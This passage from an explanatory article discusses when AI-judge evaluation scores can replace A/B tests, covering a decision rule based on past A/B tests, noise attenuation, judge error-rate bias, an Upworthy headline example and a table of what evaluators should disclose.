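A company may use the estimate to decide whether to release a new version of its product. The usual alternative is an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a judge's agreement with people cannot show when an evaluation can replace this test. The company needs to know whether changes in the score have predicted changes in user outcomes for similar past releases. Medical researchers face the same problem when a biomarker correlates with survival but a drug that improves the biomarker does not help patients live longer.

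Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proposes a rule based on past A/B tests. The company releases a change if the estimated chance that it helps users is at least 90%, drops it if that chance is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test otherwise. In an example where score changes explain 60% of the variance in user outcomes, the company would release changes that raise the score by at least 2.9 points, drop those that lower it by at least 3.0, and still need to A/B test the other 80%.

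Noise makes the relationship between score changes and user outcomes look weaker than it is. Suppose real score changes explain 60% of the real variance in user outcomes. If 80% of the variance in measured score changes and 50% of the variance in measured user outcomes is real, the observed share of explained variance will be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%. Schultzberg subtracts the known measurement noise to recover the 60%. Pooling different kinds of change, such as prompt edits and model replacements, can instead show a strong relationship even if the score doesn't predict user outcomes within either group.

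Unequal error rates can distort comparisons between models and can also reverse the apparent effect of a change. Suppose the true pass rate rises from 63% to 65%. The judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both versions, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for the old version and 0.87 for the new one. The pass rate measured by the judge then falls by 0.25 percentage points. Human labels for both versions can correct this.

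Correcting the judge does not guarantee that the score predicts what users do. Schultzberg analysed 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a website that tested headlines on its readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. Changes in this rating explained only about 2% of the variance in the effect on clicks, so the rule sent every change to an A/B test. A clear headline may give readers less reason to click, so the weak relationship is not surprising, and a better judge of clarity would not have fixed it.

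Once a company releases changes based on the score alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect users. If the relationship between scores and effects on users weakens, the remaining A/B tests may not reveal it, because they cover only changes with middling scores. Schultzberg therefore recommends running A/B tests on a random share of the changes that the rule would release directly.

Some companies have begun to make this comparison in production. Schultzberg cites a 2026 paper by Gupta and colleagues on customer support agents for a service with 100 million users. The paper compares changes in an AI judge's scores with business outcomes across deployed versions of the agents. This provides evidence on how well judge scores predict those outcomes, but not on active sampling.

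### What should an evaluator disclose?

Arawjo's checklist for studies with AI judges covers the judge's configuration, the sampling of human labels, the raters and the correction method. A study that uses an active pipeline needs to report more than this, because readers cannot recalculate the estimate from the labels alone.

| Information to publish | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| Judge's exact version, prompt and settings | Whether the measured error rates apply to all the scores |
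| Inclusion probability of every answer, labelled or not | The weights, and whether some answers had almost no chance of a label |
| Pilot labels and how they affected later sampling | Whether a lucky pilot could have biased the estimate |
| Stopping rule, with planned and actual numbers of labels | Whether the confidence interval is valid |
| Labels used to tune the judge | Whether the same labels also corrected it |
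| Raters' instructions, their agreement and whether they saw the judge's verdicts | Whether the human labels are reliable and independent of the judge |
| Judge's weighted error rates, ρ² and the effective sample size | The direction of the judge's errors and how much its scores helped |
| Results of the random audit | Whether the pipeline missed confident errors |
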